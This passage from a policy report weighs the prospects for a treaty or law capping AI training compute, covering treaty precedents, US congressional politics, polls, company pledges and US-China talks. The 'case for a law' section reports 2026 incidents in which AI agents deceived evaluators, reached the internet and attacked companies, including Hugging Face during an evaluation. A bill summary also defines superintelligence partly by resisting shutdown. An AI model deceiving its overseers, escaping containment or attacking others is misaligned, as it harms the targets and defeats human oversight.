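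A compute treaty could limit the power it delegates to adjust the ceiling. The ratified text might allow adjustments only between 10^27 and 10^25 FLOP, so that any lower ceiling would need a new domestic vote. Alternatively, it could require both the United States and China to consent to each adjustment. The Montreal Protocol's original rule required a majority that accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. Applied to compute, that rule would give the United States a veto over every adjustment and China none, so naming both countries would be fairer and easier for China to accept. But two vetoes could leave the ceiling unchanged for years, so it is important that some cuts happen automatically.

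With such a range, the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure looks like the best available precedent for a staged ceiling. It worked for CFCs partly because the largest producers came to support the cuts, and it would not by itself create similar support for limits on compute.

### Shipping: a majority that could not finish

Governments recently tried a similar shortcut for carbon emissions from ships, which make up nearly 3 per cent of the global total. In April 2025, 63 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, supported the Net-Zero Framework, which would tighten limits on fuel emissions each year and charge ships that exceeded them. Because the framework would amend an existing shipping treaty, it could enter into force without each country ratifying it separately.

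The IMO's Net-Zero Framework came up for adoption in October 2025. The United States had threatened its supporters with tariffs, port charges, sanctions and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia proposed a year's delay, and members approved this by 57 votes to 49, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to end work on the framework. The framework remained in place, unchanged, after the spring session, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), but members could now propose amendments.

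After a year's delay, delegates meeting in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 put off adoption again, although China, the EU, Brazil and the small island states still supported the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline they accepted as a basis for more talks. The framework had two sets of emissions targets, one stricter than the other. The outline would start with one set and split it into two later, but it does not specify the targets or the date of the split. It would also let companies that missed their target invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps profit from them, instead of paying into a common fund.

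Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) reports the secretary-general's explanation that IMO members must circulate any substantial change for six months before adopting it. If they approve a new text in April 2027, they could adopt it in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. The rules would then enter into force 16 months later, in February 2029. Tonga fears the same disagreements will return at the next meeting. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* reports that Tuvalu is considering a case at the International Court of Justice.

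The states that objected kept their power without ratification and used it earlier, when the members had to adopt the text. Even after adoption, states with more than half of the world's registered shipping can cancel an IMO decision by objecting in writing, so countries that wanted the framework hesitated to force a vote they might win narrowly. If the same rule applied to compute, the United States could cancel any decision alone.

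The outline also shows a risk of staging. A second stage with no date or targets is little more than a promise to negotiate again. If a compute treaty left its ceiling to such a stage, states opposed to the ceiling would have another chance to block it after its supporters had already made concessions to get the first stage.

### The AI convention and the weapons talks

The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and requires parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on compute. Governments can choose how to apply it to private companies, and the EU, for instance, has declared it will rely on its AI Act.

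Even this fairly mild treaty was not in force two years later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. The delay may be due more to a lack of urgency than to opposition. The United States signed under President Biden, and his successor is not obliged to send the convention to the Senate.

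Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, have made even less progress. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg recounts that the UN has discussed these weapons since 2013. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026. At a conference in Geneva that November, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting those negotiations. The conference agreed instead to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to make it binding.

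The U.N. talks on AI killer robots take place under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Most countries supported work towards a treaty. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

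A majority in that position can leave and write its own treaty. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, after the same weapons convention had produced only partial limits. Their ban needed 40 ratifications and entered into force in 1999 without the United States, Russia or China. It still did a great deal of good, because many of the countries that joined had laid, stored or made mines themselves. The same approach would not work for a ceiling on training compute, because a treaty without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI computing power.

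## Political opposition and support at the end of 2026

The American government's position matters most because a ceiling on training compute depends on the United States. President Trump opposes slowing AI down. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 want to regulate AI, but only some of them want the law to stop frontier training. The heads of several leading companies have called for a slower pace, but so far they have mostly promised to accept scrutiny from outsiders.

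### The case against limits

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Revell, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*, 2026), and drew a parallel with climate policy (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good". VOA quotes him as then opposing "globalist regulation", which would leave room for American rules, but Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* gives the phrase as "robust regulation", which would rule out most American rules too.

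His main reason is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he said in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Later that month he said that the American lead was a year or more and that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A limit that bound only American companies would use up that lead. Scher and colleagues and ChinaTalk estimate the lead at only six or seven months, which would leave the United States even less time to pause alone.

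Opponents also worry about economic growth. Investors see data-centre construction as a major support for the American economy, and a low limit on computing power would make many planned centres harder to justify. Shares in Micron, Intel and other chip companies fell by up to 7 per cent after AI executives called for a slowdown in September, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

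Some executives who want a slower pace run leading AI companies, which a limit on computing power could protect from newcomers. They also have a commercial reason to describe their products as powerful enough to be dangerous. Sceptics can also argue that no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe and that nobody knows how much more dangerous the next large training run would be. These points are good reasons to distrust precise forecasts, but they don't show that the next run is safe.

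Trump is willing to use federal power over AI. In June his administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline to comply, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to *Jsem dostatečná pojistka proti nevyzpytatelné umělé inteligenci, prohlásil Trump* in the Czech newspaper Lidovky.cz. This approach lets the government act quickly, but companies can't plan around it and the next president may act differently.

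### The case for a law

Supporters of binding rules point to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, deceived their evaluators, got onto the internet and attacked companies. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites a report that companies and security researchers are investigating thousands of problematic incidents.

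Much of the other evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, AP reports. In September he predicted that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' plans to Russian roulette.

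The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so it is a direct argument for stronger containment and compulsory incident reports. It supports a ceiling on training compute only if larger runs would produce agents that are harder to contain. That is plausible, and Nat Purser, an auditing specialist quoted by AP, says oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. But the incidents do not show where a ceiling should be.

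Supporters also argue that promises won't work. The White House accord of 29 September, which Trump called "morally binding", asks companies to set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies compares the accord with his own agreements, which by law had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord mostly records what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, so nobody could prove a breach. Its only firm promise is that the companies will meet regularly to set standards.

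Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary "Self-Policing" Accord* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", but those steps are audits and controls. The accord does not mention slowing development, although two of its signatories, Amodei and Elon Musk, had publicly supported that idea about two weeks earlier.

### The fight over state laws

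Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws in the same field, which lawyers call **pre-emption**. Companies would then have one set of rules instead of up to fifty. The danger for supporters of strict rules is that a weak federal law would also stop states from passing stronger ones.

The administration has already worked against one state bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, proposed requiring developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model to report safety incidents, and the largest of them to publish safety plans as well. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican state senator and won the primary with 69.5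 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

He was also one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June against the Great American AI Act, a draft House bill that would freeze state AI laws for three years. They warned that the technology industry would use the freeze in court to get state rules struck down.

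The FRONTIER Act has become part of the same dispute. As introduced, it would stop states from setting their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version may therefore gain Democratic support but lose the Republican votes it would need in the Senate.

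Leading senators from both parties were also working on a bill in September. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar wanted to require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The draft would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the decision in court. It would also override state laws. The text was still unpublished at that point. A power to block release would still let a developer train the model and use it internally.

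### What the new Congress could pass

Members of the new Democratic majorities have several proposals that go beyond reports and audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes the following:

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a federal regulator exists |
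| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna | Prohibits models that can improve their successors until federal safeguards are in place; criminal penalties for some employees |
| Framework to get AI "Under Control" | Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect | Bans superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable ones; creates a safety agency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu | Requires companies to be able to shut their systems down, and lets the government order it |

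The first three define what they would forbid mainly by an AI system's capabilities. Under the Sanders bill, for instance, the signs of superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. A compute limit could make such a ban easier to enforce, because inspectors could apply the limit before there was a model to test.

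Some members of Congress do not want to wait for 2027. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. A new group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign to halt all frontier development, with a budget of at least a million dollars and the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as its model. The group's director argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, but its founders also want to preserve American leadership, and membership does not commit anyone to a pause.

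The president could veto any of these bills, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. With at least 259 House members and 56 senators, the Democrats would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate if every member voted. They would need every Democrat, more than one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators. Democrats are not united even on milder measures. AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on pre-emption or on whether to create a Senate committee for AI.

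A president can't veto part of a bill, so supporters could attach a limit to one he needs, such as the yearly defence bill. Congress is already trying this with chip exports. One proposal for this year's bill would permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, and House leaders of both parties support adding some chip restrictions. So far, Congress agrees much more on limiting China's computing power than on limiting America's.

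### What voters have said

| Poll | Date | Question or topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, American adults | September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |
| NBC exit poll, voters | November 2026 | Importance of AI and data centres to their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| NBC exit poll, voters | November 2026 | A new data centre in their community | 76% would oppose it |

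AP's article omits the full wording of the AP-NORC question and the sample size. Reports of the NBC poll differ on its wording. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says that voters rated "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres. A voter angry about a local building project could have given the same answer as one who feared superintelligence.

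CBS exit polls of thousands of voters found that most thought AI did more harm than good. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). By one count, 41 measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, and the industry won only one.

Carbon pricing raised power bills, and its opponents used that against it. With AI, critics blame the industry's growth for higher bills, so a politician can present restrictions as a way to keep bills down. But a limit on training might not reduce bills much, since companies could fill the same data centres with chips that run models for customers. People who object to a nearby data centre may also be satisfied if it is built in another state instead.

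None of these polls included a question about a specific law. To estimate support for a compute ceiling, a pollster would have to explain what it would forbid and might cost, then ask whether people would still want it if China refused to join. General support can disappear once a policy imposes costs. In Australia, both main parties promised emissions trading in 2007, and one of them repealed the carbon price seven years later. The 64 per cent figure suggests that voters will consider a politician's proposal to slow AI down, but it is little evidence of whether they would defend a compute ceiling in its third year.

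### The companies: pacing without a cap

The industry's own debate began in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly about the dangers. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development until safeguards could catch up. His main proposals were independent evaluators based permanently inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers, and more international cooperation. He also wanted American law to require transparency and outside audits from every frontier developer. He said he was not trying to halt development.

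OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to let evaluators in. He had already told G7 leaders in June that the world needed an international forum to set testing standards. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, posted that "Dario is right". These commitments are useful, and an evaluator inside a company might notice a dangerous training run earlier than a regulator could. But an evaluator without legal powers can't stop the run, and none of the three proposals sets a maximum amount of compute.

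A company could sincerely support a slower pace and still oppose a cap, because it might fear that the government would set the cap badly or that foreign rivals would ignore it. Evaluators also burden a company far less than giving up its next model would. Amodei himself concedes that a limit the United States and China could verify may not be achievable, according to Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026).

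Chip companies have the most obvious reason to resist limits, because they earn money from every new data centre. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Huang lost his job in November 2026 after an alleged Chinese spy scandal, and Trump helped to get him reinstated. Nvidia has since looked for lobbyists with ties to the Democrats. Huang's lobbying concerned exports rather than limits on training, but it shows how much access the largest chip supplier has to the president who would have to sign any such limits.

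### China and the talks with Washington

The Chinese foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had asked the United States to keep advanced chips from China as well as to slow down, so these reactions are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat an equal limit on both countries. But Beijing has not offered such a limit, and its latest five-year plan calls for China to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

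Beijing says it wants international rules. In 2025 President Xi promoted a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute. The United States might have to offer China some access to chips in return for accepting a ceiling with inspections. The restrictions now before Congress would make that harder to offer.

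When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as promising another exchange by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that nobody had specified which incidents would be serious enough to report.

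War on the Rocks (2026) classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, such as the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963. These measures can prevent accidents from becoming wars, but the new dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. Governments can also abandon such measures easily. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia said it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this kind.

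The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said the agreement also ruled out letting AI act autonomously in major military actions. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Neither the September nor the November meeting produced an announced limit on training.

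Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both countries have reasons to keep talking, including a trade truce that lasts only until 10 January 2027. Further talks might help with a small step, such as defining which incidents to report. A training limit would need far more preparation, since the two governments have not publicly agreed that they want one.

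### Other governments and the Paris declaration

Many other governments want stronger oversight than Trump does. On the day of his UN speech, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports.

A smaller group signed a declaration led by President Macron of France on 9 November, after a video meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists the signatory states as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Global News reports that Japan also endorsed it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed as well. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

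The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) support independent evaluations, a public collection of results in a standard format, and early warnings of serious incidents. They also want developers to be able to shut their models down. The declaration presents these steps as a way to spread AI as well as control it. Its stated aim is "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption".

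Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, does not object to its contents but expects it to fail unless regulators follow up. The French announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), so a company that ignored its promises would suffer only embarrassment.

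The six states have little power to impose a limit themselves. Of the thirteen developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP, only Mistral is based in one of them. They could still make a later limit easier to administer, because a standard format for evaluations and incident reports would give regulators comparable information from several countries. Britain, whose prime minister joined the meeting, plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Unlike the Paris declaration, a G20 agreement would need the consent of both the United States and China.
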